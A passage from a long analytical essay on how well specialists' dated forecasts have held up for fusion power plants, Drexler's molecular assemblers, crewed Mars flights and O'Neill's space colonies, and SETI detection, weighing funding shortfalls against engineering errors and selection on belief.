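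Ten of the 26 commercial estimates are jokes. Removing these doubtful entries steepens the decline from 4.3 to about 5.8 years a decade, but the trend is still indistinguishable from chance (*p* ≈ 0.2). For demonstration plants, dropping the 1989 remark leaves 22 estimates, which show a decline since 2000 of about 5.7 years a decade (*p* ≈ 0.02). Published estimates for a first plant have therefore probably become shorter this century.

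If forecasters held to a fixed date, the distance would shrink by ten years every decade, so a shorter distance alone does not show that the forecasts are on schedule. Adding each of the four headline numbers to its year gives an expected first plant in 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date slipped by nearly three decades between 1992 and 2012, then held steady. If it continues to hold, that is better evidence of progress than the falling number of years.

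Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls a worse pattern from 60 years in plasma physics. He wrote that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 30 years away when they were 30 years old. The official documents don't match this exactly, since American planners in 1976 still hoped for a reactor in about 22 years, but the estimates did lengthen up to the early 2000s.

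Takeda also has an interest in the answer as co-founder and chief strategist of Kyoto Fusioneering, although the review lists only his Kyushu University address. When he summarized the review for Gizmodo, he repeated the estimates of 28.3 and 17.8 years but left out the earlier 19.3. The omission hides the rise in the 1990s, so the estimates seem only to have fallen.

### Whether missing money explains the missed dates

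Defenders of fusion's record say that the early dates depended on funding that governments never provided. The British physicist Steven Cowley made this point about the 1976 plan in an interview with *The New Yorker*, which Steger (2021) quotes. He said that the plan's lowest budget, about a billion of today's dollars a year, led to "Fusion Never", and that the United States had spent about that much. The plan's own summary is a little less final, with a practical system that "might never be built" at the lowest level of effort.

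The table compares American spending with the plan year by year. It combines figures from the auditors, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, and the American Institute of Physics bulletins AIP (1994) and AIP for 1998. The figures converted to 1978 dollars are approximate because the conversion uses consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Actual budget | In 1978 dollars | Plan, level II (reactor in 2005) | Plan, level III (reactor in 1998) |
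|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $466 million | $305 million | $389 million | $715 million |
| 1986 | $362 million | $215 million | $506 million | $794 million |
| 1994 | $344 million | $150 million | $689 million | $1,030 million |
| 1998 | $232 million | $93 million | $683 million | $654 million |

By 1998, when the level III reactor should have started, the programme was receiving about a seventh of what either level required. The $790 million budget of 2025 is worth about $160 million in 1978 dollars, roughly half the 1983 figure. The cuts also wasted earlier work. According to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*, officials dedicated a large new machine at the Livermore laboratory in California on 21 February 1986, after nearly a decade of work and almost a billion dollars. They shut it down the same day for lack of money, and nobody ever switched it on.

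The defence that funding fell short is sound for the 1976 plan. Nobody tested its forecast of a reactor in 1998 because nobody paid for the work, and the planners' warning about the lowest level of effort has held up well. They stated in advance how much money the forecast required each year, so the usual objection that any forecaster can blame the budget afterwards does not apply.

The budget explanation applies to few of the other forecasts. Bhabha and Cockcroft did not specify a budget. The 1976 planners estimated that the United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort, so American cuts can explain only part of why no other country has a fusion power plant.

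Projects that received their funding were also late. ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which cost $314 million, to start in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma in December 1982. The Department of Energy then hoped for break-even in 1986, which the machine never reached. Budget cuts may have affected planned upgrades, but the auditors called this machine the flagship of the programme, and tokamaks lost less from the cuts than rival designs did. ITER's start slipped by 18 years while its partners continued to pay. The National Ignition Facility's managers aimed to ignite fuel by 2012 and succeeded ten years later. The planning fallacy or unforeseen difficulty explains such delays better than a shortage of money does, and neither explanation requires the planners to have been unusually strong believers in fusion.

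Even a sound conditional forecast doesn't give a government the date it asked for unless somebody also predicts the budget, and knowing plasma physics doesn't help a physicist predict what Congress will spend. Insiders may even be worse at predicting budgets, since people who think fusion is urgently needed may expect governments to agree with them. Congress set its target for 2000 in the same act that left the funding to later years, so anyone who repeated the date without the funding schedule presented a conditional forecast as an unconditional one.

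Today's private forecasts have a similar weakness, because the companies can blame too little support if the early 2030s pass without a plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems suggested in 2021 that it would need more support from the Department of Energy to succeed. According to AIP, Helion told Congress that manufacturing, licensing and deployment would require federal help. A contributor to Gizmodo's article said progress would be proportional to funding.

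### Progress in plasma performance

Measured results supported physicists' optimism. In 1976, by ERDA's figures, the hydrogen nuclei in typical machines reached about 6 to 17 million degrees Celsius, and a reactor needed more than 100 million. By 1983 researchers had reached 80 million, though not yet with enough density and confinement at the same time.

The usual measure of progress is the fusion triple product, which multiplies the plasma's density, its temperature and the time for which it holds its energy. According to the IAEA booklet, the triple product has doubled every 1.8 years on average since the invention of the tokamak, a rate that gives a thousandfold improvement in 18 years. But progress slowed after magnetic machines set their highest values in the 1990s. Those records still stood in the early 2020s, while researchers waited for ITER.

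The National Ignition Facility achieved the first scientific gain in 2022, using lasers. The Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Energy* treats the result as a boost for laser-based designs, not as a step in the main magnetic programme. The laboratory obtained a larger gain in July 2023, according to the IAEA's *Fusion Outlook 2023* (2023). No magnetic machine had matched that gain by Shankland's 2026 count, although American planners had been forecasting dates for magnetic machines since 1976.

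Rapid progress on the triple product could have misled even unbiased people. Someone who watched it rise through the 1970s and 1980s could reasonably expect break-even within a few years. But ERDA's planners warned that theory predicted plasma would lose energy in a significantly different way just above the temperatures their machines had reached. They also listed 21 areas in which a demonstration reactor needed tests, only four of which concerned plasma physics. The other 17 included materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment, tritium handling, maintenance and cost. These areas were also vulnerable to the cuts. The Department of Energy told the auditors in 1983 that low budgets had slowed its materials research, while it kept the tokamak experiments going.

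## Dated forecasts of molecular assemblers

Specialists who predicted in the 1990s when the first molecular assembler would be built gave dates between 2000 and 2025, but nobody has built one. Their forecasts are harder to interpret than those for fusion because experts disagreed about whether an assembler was possible, and because most people who now use the word "nanotechnology" mean something else by it.

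### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Drexler set out his proposal for a general audience in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions to bring them together. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule against a chosen site until the two bonded, and then fetch the next one. In letters to Richard Smalley, Drexler argued that moving parts a million times smaller can repeat their motions a million times as often, so a factory built from them would make a million times as much for its weight. Baum (2003) introduced the letters for a chemists' magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

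Drexler wrote that he introduced the word "nanotechnology" for this idea in the mid-1980s, although the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Governments later adopted a much broader meaning, covering almost any work on structures of about 100 nanometres or less (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, founded in 2000, has spent billions of dollars on such research. Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to limit the confusion. In *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*, Merkle complained that people were applying the word "nanotechnology" to stain-resistant trousers and sun lotion.

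The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, wanted some of this money for molecular manufacturing. Its staff wrote in *Is the Revolution Real?* that the government had allocated no money directly to that goal.

Forecasts of nanotechnology are difficult to score because the word covers both molecular assemblers and more ordinary products with very small features. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999) reported that data-storage devices already relied on films only a few atoms thick. A prediction of a commercial nanotechnology product by 2000 would have been right if these films counted, but wrong if the product had to come from an assembler.

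Supporters of assemblers can also rely on the prestige of the broader field. Zyvex Labs, a company that promotes atomically precise manufacturing, says on its website that "true molecular nanotechnology" is years away, and supports its case with Smalley's 1999 testimony to Congress on the enormous benefits of nanotechnology. But Smalley had said two years earlier that abundance would probably not come from a universal assembler. Drexler himself counted protein engineering and organic synthesis as progress towards molecular manufacturing. They may well be, but most people in those fields are working on something else, so their successes are weak evidence for when assemblers might be built.

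### Wired's five dates

In 1995 the magazine Wired published dates from five experts for the first molecular assembler.

| Expert | Background | Date | Years allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | Chemist, co-discoverer of a new form of carbon | 2000 | 5 |
| Robert Birge | Chemist who worked on computer memory made from proteins | 2005 | 10 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer scientist and advocate of molecular manufacturing | 2010 | 15 |
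| Eric Drexler | Author of the proposal | 2015 | 20 |
| Donald Brenner | Materials scientist who simulated molecules on computers | 2025 | 30 |

The mean date is 2011, and all five dates have passed. Drexler gave the second-latest date, so the person most committed to the idea was not the most optimistic. If Drexler and Hall count as insiders and the other three as adjacent experts, the insiders' mean is 2012.5 and the adjacent experts' is 2010. Selection on belief should make the insiders' dates earlier, not later, but a gap of two and a half years between such small groups means very little.

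The table also leaves out the many people who thought the assembler impossible. MIT Technology Review reported in 1999 that few chemists, physicists or materials scientists saw any evidence that assemblers would be possible, and that many of the believers were computer scientists.

When Smalley gave Wired the year 2000 in 1995, he may not have meant Drexler's machine. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he called himself a fan of Drexler and gave copies of Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University, where he worked. He also wanted to build "nanofingers" from carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, and use two of them like chopsticks. In 1997, when Pescovitz asked him in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* how long it would be until nanotechnology really took off, Smalley replied that there was "no sensible way of telling right now". He doubted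 that a robot could place atoms one at a time, but thought it might work with a catalyst or an enzyme at its fingertip. He could have meant a pair of nanotube fingers or a tool with an enzyme on the end, either of which is much less than a factory that can make almost anything.

### Other dates, from 1991 to 2004

Drexler made his best-known forecast at a US Senate hearing in June 1992. Senator Al Gore asked him what advances he would expect by 2010 if the field received as much support as biotechnology had in the previous ten years. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual reply, that "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

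Drexler's answer to Gore implied large-scale applications by about 2007. Three years later he told Wired that the first assembler, which would have to come before them, would arrive in 2015. His expectations may have slipped by less than eight years, since a date that "would not be surprising" can be earlier than a best guess. Gore's question also made the forecast conditional on funding that never came, but Drexler called the figure his common answer, so he had presumably given it to people who had not specified a budget.

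In 1993 Drexler also wrote in Wired that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", according to Elon University's database of predictions. He was extrapolating the shrinking of computer components to the size of molecules. His 2015 date for the assembler may have come from this trend, but shrinking transistors does not by itself produce a machine that can place molecules.

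Drexler had been more careful in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), written with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. In the chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, they called the timetable unpredictable and asked whether nanotechnology would take ten, fifty or a hundred years. By 1999 advocates of molecular manufacturing were conceding to MIT Technology Review that their vision would take decades.

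Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, considered it plausible that an assembler could be developed in one to two decades, or by 2014 to 2024. They wrote that most estimates ranged from one to four decades and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected it to take longer. The inventor Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome disease and poverty by the 2020s.

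Between 1992 and 2004, the people closest to the idea of molecular assemblers kept predicting that they were roughly one to two decades away. The predicted date came no closer despite twelve years of research, much as in fusion before 2000. Lack of money partly excuses this, since governments never paid for a programme to build an assembler. But unlike the American fusion planners of 1976, these forecasters published no budget alongside their dates. An essay on the website Nanotechnology Now argued that the timing depended much more on politics than on technology, an argument that makes missed dates as easy to excuse as they are in fusion.

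### The Drexler–Smalley exchange of 2003

Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers could not work. Drexler replied with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters between them. They argued about whether assemblers were feasible, and neither gave a date for when one might be built.

Smalley first objected that a robot hand placing individual atoms would need fingers made of atoms, which would be too fat to fit into the space around the reaction and too sticky to release what they carried. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells, make precise molecules without them. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, then made a stronger argument.

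Smalley had explained to Pescovitz that a chemical reaction depends on 10 or 20 atoms near the two that form a bond. Each can move in three directions, which makes up to 60 motions to control, and a robot arm controls only a few. He agreed that an arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Preventing this would take a tool like an enzyme, a large molecule that surrounds the reactants and guides them. He said enzymes work only in water, and living things cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. An assembler would therefore either be limited to products like those of biology or need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

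Drexler's best reply was that most of those 60 motions need no separate control. Bonds hold the atoms in a molecule in place, so the machine has to position only the molecule. Keeping reactive molecules apart everywhere except at the chosen site would prevent most unwanted reactions. At that site, the machine would hold the reactants in the best orientation while natural vibration brought them together more than a trillion times a second. He calculated that, with suitably chosen molecules, each step could take about a millionth of a second and be as reliable as a switch in a computer.

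The central disagreement is over how many reactions are suitable. Drexler wrote that if one reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley thought the list of reactions that worked would be "very, very short". Drexler could cite theoretical calculations and the great variety of things that chemists already make, but he had no working example. Smalley's doubt was therefore reasonable, but the lack of an example did not justify his conclusion that assemblers were impossible, or his claim that Drexler had implicitly agreed with him by failing to supply a working strategy.

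The Foresight Institute later attacked Smalley's claim that enzymes need water. Chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and some can act on vapours with no liquid present. These findings refute his claim about known enzymes, but they do not show that an enzyme-like tool could build silicon or diamond, which was why he had raised the subject.

Both men had interests beyond the chemistry. Baum reported that Smalley feared speculation about dangerous self-replicating machines would cost the field public support, while Drexler wanted the government to review and pursue his programme. In his open letter, Drexler also quoted Smalley's maxim that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Smalley himself underestimated the time needed in his forecast for 2000.

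### The National Academies review of 2006

Congress had asked for an expert opinion on a narrower question. Under the National Research Council's *Statement of Task*, the committee had to determine whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine placing them, was feasible for manufacturing. The committee decided to consider machines for building complex objects as well, and published its conclusions in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

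The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and devices, but noted that errors accumulate as the number of parts grows because simple self-assembly cannot correct them. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the eventual speed, error rate or efficiency of the more ambitious machines. Researchers could model the necessary tools on computers but could not build them. The committee also reported that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do.

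The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, a flattering precedent because the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. But the committee also put space elevators in the same tradition, and nobody has built one.

The review's only date concerned lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips. The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest printed features kept halving every five years, factories would work at atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. Patrick Arnett of IBM, whom Drexler and his co-authors quoted in their 1991 book, had extended a similar curve, which reached atomic scale in about 2020. The 26-year difference shows how sensitive such extrapolations are to the assumed rate.

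At least one committee member, Peter Diamandis, had ties to the field, since he also sat on the Foresight Institute's board. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a post on the institute's blog, Christine welcomed the review and guessed that Diamandis had been influential in this part of it. Even so, the committee gave no date for an assembler.

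### What later work supports

Drexler's 2003 letters described a route in stages. Researchers would first use self-assembly, and perhaps scanning probes, to make molecular machines in solution. They would then use those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, and use that control to build better machines.

Work on DNA and proteins supports the first stage. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed that many short strands of DNA could fold a long strand into chosen shapes, a method known as DNA origami. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins on a computer. But these results don't show that the later stages will work. The structures generally form in water through random molecular motion, which is closer to the chemistry Smalley had in mind than to a dry factory with conveyors.

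The statistician Cosma Shalizi found *Engines of Creation* convincing when he read it around 1990, but had stopped believing in its vision by 2004. In a July 2026 update to his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995), he wrote that molecular technology had not developed as Drexler envisioned, and that even people inspired by the book had turned to "wet, stochastic and dirty" projects. He did not think this was because they were too stupid or conservative to understand the idea. He also credited Drexler's vision with making real nanotechnology happen sooner.

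Scanning probes, microscopes with a tip fine enough to move single atoms, offer a more direct test of the 2003 dispute. That year Freitas and Merkle published a theoretical analysis of a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In an experiment reported in 2026, Cowie and colleagues placed such pairs on silicon without water or enzymes. Smalley's statement that any such system would need a liquid medium was therefore too strong.

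His doubt about the length of the list has held up better. The experiment demonstrated only a narrow set of reactions. Its steps also failed far more often than a computer's switches do, although Drexler had predicted they would be equally reliable. Better tools may reduce those failures, but 23 years after the exchange, nobody has shown that the method works for the wide range of materials a general-purpose assembler would need.

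## Dated forecasts of space settlement and crewed flights to Mars

Since the late 1960s, planners have repeatedly expected people to reach Mars within one to three decades, and nobody has gone. American astronauts landed on the Moon earlier than official forecasters had expected. The forecasts were wrong in opposite directions largely because a government paid for the Moon landing and none has paid for a crewed flight to Mars. Engineers also made large technical mistakes, especially about launch costs.

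### A visit, a base and a settlement

A forecast of people on Mars can refer to any of three goals. On a visit, a crew lands, explores and goes home, as the Apollo 11 astronauts did after 21 hours on the Moon. A permanently staffed base always has people in it, but they come and go, and depend on supplies from Earth. A self-sustaining settlement could survive if those supplies stopped.

Portree's *Humans to Mars* (2001), a monograph for NASA, is the fullest history of Mars planning. In a later blog post, *Bridging the Gap Between Space Station and Mars*, he calls himself a space advocate. He thinks planners should aim for a science base like those in Antarctica, which might lead to the self-sustaining colony that some advocates want. He adds that nobody knows whether Martian gravity, a third as strong as Earth's, would prevent the bone loss that astronauts suffer in orbit. Settlers could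 not raise children there without knowing this, although a crew could visit for a few weeks.

Forecasters have often moved quickly from first landings to bases and settlements. In 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told a White House group that astronauts could land on Mars in 1982 and that NASA could have a base for 50 people there by 1989. In 1990 the engineers Robert Zubrin and David Baker wrote that the bases in their plan could evolve into a "mostly self-sufficient Mars settlement". They gave dates for the first flights but not for the settlement.

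### Mars plans from von Braun to Zubrin

Between about 1950 and 2000, people inside and outside NASA carried out more than 1,000 studies of crewed Mars missions. Portree describes 50 of them, which he chose to represent the technology, so an average of their dates would not be reliable.

Many of the dates were design assumptions rather than forecasts. Earth and Mars line up for an economical flight only every 26 months, and engineers have to pick one of these openings before they can work out how heavy a spacecraft must be. The NASA researchers who began the agency's first Mars study in 1959 used an opening in 1971 but warned that they did not mean to imply a real flight that year. In 1993, NASA planners chose a 2007 opening because it was a difficult case.

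Von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile in Germany, published the first detailed American plan for a crewed flight to Mars in the early 1950s. He proposed sending 70 people in ten ships, with 950 rocket flights to assemble the fleet in orbit. In 1954 he wrote that people would certainly go to Mars, but that it would be "a century or more" before they were ready.

By August 1969 von Braun was proposing that the first crew should leave in November 1981, about 70 years earlier than the date he had given 15 years before. Selection on belief cannot explain the change, because the same person made both forecasts and had joined the field long before. Apollo 11 had landed two weeks earlier, which gave him good evidence that NASA could carry out very large projects. NASA also needed a new large project, and its administrator, Thomas Paine, had asked him to add an early Mars expedition to the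 agency's plan.

The plan was written for the Space Task Group, which President Nixon had set up to recommend what should follow Apollo. Von Braun assumed that NASA's budget would reach $7 billion a year in 1975, and Paine spoke of about $9 billion later in the decade. A Gallup poll that summer found 53% of Americans against a Mars mission and 39% in favour. The group's report in September recommended only a landing before the end of the century. Nixon rejected even its least ambitious option, according to Logsdon's *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*. NASA's budget proposal for 1971 was $3.38 billion.

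Paine later chaired a national commission on space, which in 1986 proposed a Mars base by 2035. His revised timetable allowed 49 years for a base, compared with von Braun's 20.

President George H. W. Bush tried again in 1989. NASA spent 90 days preparing a plan whose fastest version put astronauts on Mars in 2011. The agency's cost analysts estimated $258 billion for a return to the Moon and a first Mars expedition, including a 55% reserve. NASA's administrator, Richard Truly, had the cost section removed and most copies shredded because the figures were politically unacceptable, but they leaked. Al Gore, the senator who later questioned Drexler about nanotechnology, said the administration first needed "a mission to reality". Congress gave the initiative no money in the 1991 budget. Platoff, who had worked as a librarian for the NASA engineers on the initiative, found in *Eyes on the Red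 Planet* (2001) that practically all of the agency's long-term plans included crewed Mars missions as the logical next step after the Moon.

Zubrin and Baker, who worked for the aerospace company Martin Marietta, asked whether the United States could send people to Mars within the decade and answered, "Absolutely". They designed a plan called Mars Direct to make the mission affordable. A robotic lander would leave in December 1996 and make 107 tons of rocket propellant, mostly from Martian air. The crew would follow in January 1999, once the propellant for their return was ready. The plan required no station or assembly in orbit.

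NASA based most of its later plans on the idea. But its planners thought the return vehicle was too small for a six-month journey, and in 1993 they estimated that each spacecraft would weigh 60 to 75 tons, compared with Zubrin and Baker's estimate of 30 to 40. Part of the difference came from NASA's larger crew, which had six people instead of four. Zubrin and Baker also seem to have underestimated the engineering, but this was a much smaller error than the misjudgment of Congress.

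### Musk's dates

Elon Musk's forecasts are unusual because his own company would build the rockets and could pay for much of the work. In 2016 he said that SpaceX could launch people in 2024 and land them in 2025. In 2020 he was highly confident of a landing in about six years, and in 2022 he suggested 2029. In 2025 he thought landings might begin in 2029 but 2031 was more likely. His expected landing date had therefore slipped from 2025 to 2031 in nine years. In 2026, as described earlier, he gave the Moon priority over Mars.

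He gave much longer estimates for a settlement. In 2016 he said that a self-sustaining civilization on Mars would take 40 to 100 years, but in 2020 he spoke of a million people there by 2050. Missing the date for the first landing is only weak evidence about the later goal, though it leaves less time to reach it.

Lack of government money explains Musk's missed dates less well than NASA's. SpaceX's Mars flights depend on reliable refuelling in orbit, which the company had not demonstrated by July 2026. The planning fallacy would produce such delays, and a founder's habit of setting deadlines to hurry his staff would too. Bold dates also bring publicity, which is another reason to announce them.

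The table gives the delay ratio for some of these forecasts. A ratio above 1 means that the date has passed.

| Forecast | Goal | Date | Delay ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Braun, 1954 | Visit | 2054 or later | 0.7 at most |
| Von Braun for NASA, 1969 | Visit | 1982 | 4.4 |
| Von Braun for NASA, 1969 | Base | 1989 | 2.9 |
| National commission, 1986 | Base | 2035 | 0.8 |
| NASA's 90-day study, 1989 | Visit | 2011 | 1.7 |
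| Zubrin and Baker, 1990 | Visit | 1999 | 4.0 |
| Musk, 2016 | Visit | 2025 | 1.1 |

The ratio rises fastest for forecasts that allowed the least time, which partly explains why Zubrin and Baker look worse than Bush's planners. Zubrin and Baker's forecast was also conditional, since it described what NASA could do if it had the funding.

### O'Neill's colony and the price of a launch

The best-known space settlement plan of the 1970s was for large rotating cylinders in space, with farmland on the inside, rather than a settlement on the Moon or Mars. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, proposed it in 1974. The first settlement would house 10,000 people at L5, a point in the Moon's orbit where an object can stay in a stable position. O'Neill gave 1988 as the earliest date for it. Supporters founded the L5 Society in 1975 and adopted the slogan "L5 in '95". A later section on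 the history of the pro-space movement covers the society's members and defectors.

O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, roughly what Apollo had cost. Only about 10,000 of the colony's roughly 500,000 tonnes would come from Earth, because an electromagnetic launcher would throw the raw materials off the Moon. The estimate still depended on cheap launches. NASA was then developing the Space Shuttle, and in 1970 the president's science advisers quoted a forecast of $5 million a flight, or 1% of the cost of a Saturn V, the rocket used for the Apollo missions. NASA expected the first flight in 1978. Portree gives the Shuttle's maximum cargo as about 30 tonnes.

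The Shuttle flights needed for O'Neill's colony can be estimated roughly as follows:

1. Moving a tonne from low orbit to L5 takes about two more tonnes of propellant and tanks. Delivering 10,000 tonnes to L5 therefore means launching about 30,000 tonnes.
2. At 30 tonnes a flight, this takes 1,000 flights.
3. Finishing them between 1978 and 1988 requires 100 flights a year.
4. At $5 million each, they cost $5 billion, or a sixth of O'Neill's budget.

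The Shuttle first flew in April 1981. It flew nine times in its busiest year and 135 times in the 30 years before it retired. Including development, each flight cost about $1.5 billion on average in 2010 dollars. That is around $270 million in 1970 dollars, more than 50 times the forecast.

At the real launch price, with nothing else changed, the launches cost about $270 billion and the colony about $295 billion, ten times O'Neill's estimate. At the real flight rate, even with nine flights every year, the last cargo arrives in the 2090s. O'Neill later planned to use a bigger cargo rocket made from Shuttle parts, which would have needed fewer flights, but nobody built it.

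The error about launches was therefore enough to defeat the plan, though a cheap Shuttle alone would not have made it succeed. The original $30 billion was about nine years of NASA's entire budget at the 1971 level, and no government had offered to pay it. Nobody has yet mined the Moon or built a launcher there. O'Neill expected the colonists to earn their living by building satellites to beam solar power to Earth, but no electricity company has ever ordered one.

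The cost of a flight also depended partly on demand, because NASA had to pay staff and maintain launch pads however rarely the Shuttle flew. Advocates noticed the problem quite early. In 1983 the Planetary Society, a private group, commissioned a Mars plan that allowed $2 billion for 18 Shuttle launches. Adjusted for inflation, this was about eight times the 1970 price per flight, and still much too low.

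### The Moon landing that came early

Official forecasters were too pessimistic about when people would reach the Moon. At the end of 1959, NASA's first long-range plan scheduled the first human flight there for "beyond 1970". A year later, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers, chaired by the chemist Donald Hornig, concluded that a landing could not happen until after 1975. The panel expected a landing to cost $26 billion to $38 billion more than flights around the Earth and Moon. The space forecasts that the RAND Corporation collected from a panel in 1964 are discussed with the other questionnaires.

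Apollo landed on the Moon in July 1969, more than five years before the advisers had thought possible. NASA's insiders had forecast an earlier date than the advisers, who were mostly experts in adjacent fields, and were closer to being right. Discounting the insiders' optimism in 1960 would have made the forecast less accurate.

The panel did better on cost. Apollo cost about $25 billion, close to the bottom of the panel's range. Its members had a fair idea of the work involved, but they were advising a president who, Logsdon reports, "couldn't care less whether a man ever reached the moon". Few people in 1960 could have predicted that the next president would be willing to pay for a moon landing.

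In April 1961 the Soviet Union launched the first person into orbit. President Kennedy asked his vice president to find a space project with dramatic results that the United States could win. The following month Kennedy committed the country to landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. His speechwriters had considered a 1967 deadline, but his advisers persuaded him to leave room for delays.

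Before Kennedy's decision, NASA had expected its budget to rise gradually to $2.5 billion during the 1960s. It reached $5.25 billion in 1965.

The deadline also changed the design. Portree explains that engineers considered assembling the lunar spacecraft in Earth orbit or building an enormous rocket called Nova, either of which would have helped a later Mars expedition. In 1962 NASA instead chose to send a small lander down from a ship waiting in lunar orbit. This was the quickest and cheapest way to meet the deadline because one Saturn V could launch everything, but it left NASA without the giant rocket or practice in assembling spacecraft in orbit.

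Government support declined even before the Moon landing. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, warned President Johnson in 1966 that the agency was already dismantling some of the capabilities it had built up. In August 1968 Webb ordered the first steps in closing the Saturn V production line. Senator J. W. Fulbright later said the most important reason for going to the Moon had been to beat the Russians. That goal gave no reason to continue to Mars. Von Braun's 1969 forecast extrapolated from Apollo's achievements to a period when this competition had ended.

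### Engineering errors and demand errors

An engineering error is a mistake about how long a project will take, or what it will cost, once someone pays for it. A demand error is a mistake about whether or when anyone will pay. The Shuttle price forecasts were mainly engineering errors, and Musk's missed dates probably are too. The 1969 and 1989 plans failed because of demand errors, and nobody tested their engineering. The pessimistic Moon forecasts were also mostly demand errors, but they underestimated the willingness to pay.

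In 1969 the Space Task Group accepted that NASA had the competence and technology to land on Mars within 15 years, but its members disagreed about whether the country should do so. Robert Seamans, the secretary of the Air Force and a former senior NASA official, opposed a commitment to Mars and worried that the group would recommend a politically impossible programme.

Technical forecasts often leave out demand. NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980-2000* (1976), which agency staff prepared with help from outside experts, predicted what technology would be available, as part of a study of which missions were feasible. Such a forecast can be accurate even if none of the missions takes place, but a reader may mistake a list of feasible missions for a list of likely ones.

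Brown (1985), in *Space Ventures and Society*, a report for NASA from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, paid more attention to demand. He concluded that the history of exploration and colonization offered one solid reason for optimism about space, the chance that investors would get enough wealth, knowledge or power in return. Though an enthusiast, he thought his most optimistic scenario would require not only rockets but something closer to a new spiritual ideal, shared around the world.

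Selection on belief could produce both kinds of error. A person's forecast for a crewed flight to Mars is the sum of the years they expect to pass before someone funds it and the years they expect the work to take after that. People with a short total are more likely to join the field, whichever part makes it short. If the two estimates are independent and both follow bell curves, each contributes to the shift in the field's average forecast in proportion to its variance.

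Suppose estimates of the engineering time have a standard deviation of 5 years, and estimates of the wait for money have a standard deviation of 15. If 10% of people enter the field and the correlation between belief and entry is 0.3, as in the earlier model, the field's average date is about 8.3 years too early. That error divides in proportion to the variances, 25 and 225, so about 0.8 years come from optimism about engineering and 7.5 from optimism about money. These figures are invented, but they show that selection mainly produces errors about whatever potential recruits disagreed on most. They probably disagreed most about the chemistry in the case of molecular assemblers, and about whether anyone would pay in the case of Mars after Apollo, where selection should therefore mostly have produced demand errors.

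After people join the field, their engineering errors are also easier to correct than their political ones, because an engine that falls short of expectations fails a test. When Congress gives less support than they expected, they can blame a particular president or a bad budget year, and colleagues who also care about Mars are unlikely to point out that most people don't.

The largest errors in the Mars plans were about money, which fits this account. It also fits a simpler one, in which NASA's leaders doubted they would get the money but asked for it anyway. Truly would hardly have removed the cost estimates in 1989 if he had expected Congress to accept them. Von Braun likewise proposed his much earlier date in 1969, when NASA was looking for its next programme. Funding incentives would explain both cases even if no one was especially optimistic in private.

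An anonymous survey could help to separate the two explanations. It would ask Mars specialists and engineers in other fields how likely a government or company is to pay for a landing by 2040, and how long the work would take once the money was available. Published plans usually combine these two questions. If selection on belief is responsible, the specialists should be more optimistic than the other engineers about funding, even when no budget depends on their answer.

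## Probabilities and detection dates in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

Enough money and skill might produce a fusion plant or a Mars landing, but they cannot put a civilization within range of a telescope. SETI researchers' dates for a first detection therefore depend on their estimates of how many civilizations exist. Two of those dates, 2000 and 2025, have passed without a detection. This is weak evidence that nobody is there, because astronomers have covered only a minute part of what they would need to search.

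### The Drake equation and the 1961 meeting

Frank Drake searched two nearby stars for radio signals in 1960. A year later he invited a dozen astronomers, engineers and biologists to Green Bank, West Virginia, to estimate the chance that anyone in the Galaxy was transmitting, according to Discover's *Drake's Brave Guess*. He told Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50* that his equation became the agenda for the meeting. It multiplies seven factors to give N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that people on Earth could detect:

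N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Value usually attributed to the 1961 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed in the Galaxy each year | 1 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| ne | Planets in each such system that could support life | 1 to 5 |
| fl | Share of those planets where life begins | 1 |
| fi | Share of living planets where intelligence evolves | 1 |
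| fc | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| L | Years for which they remain detectable | 1,000 to 100 million |

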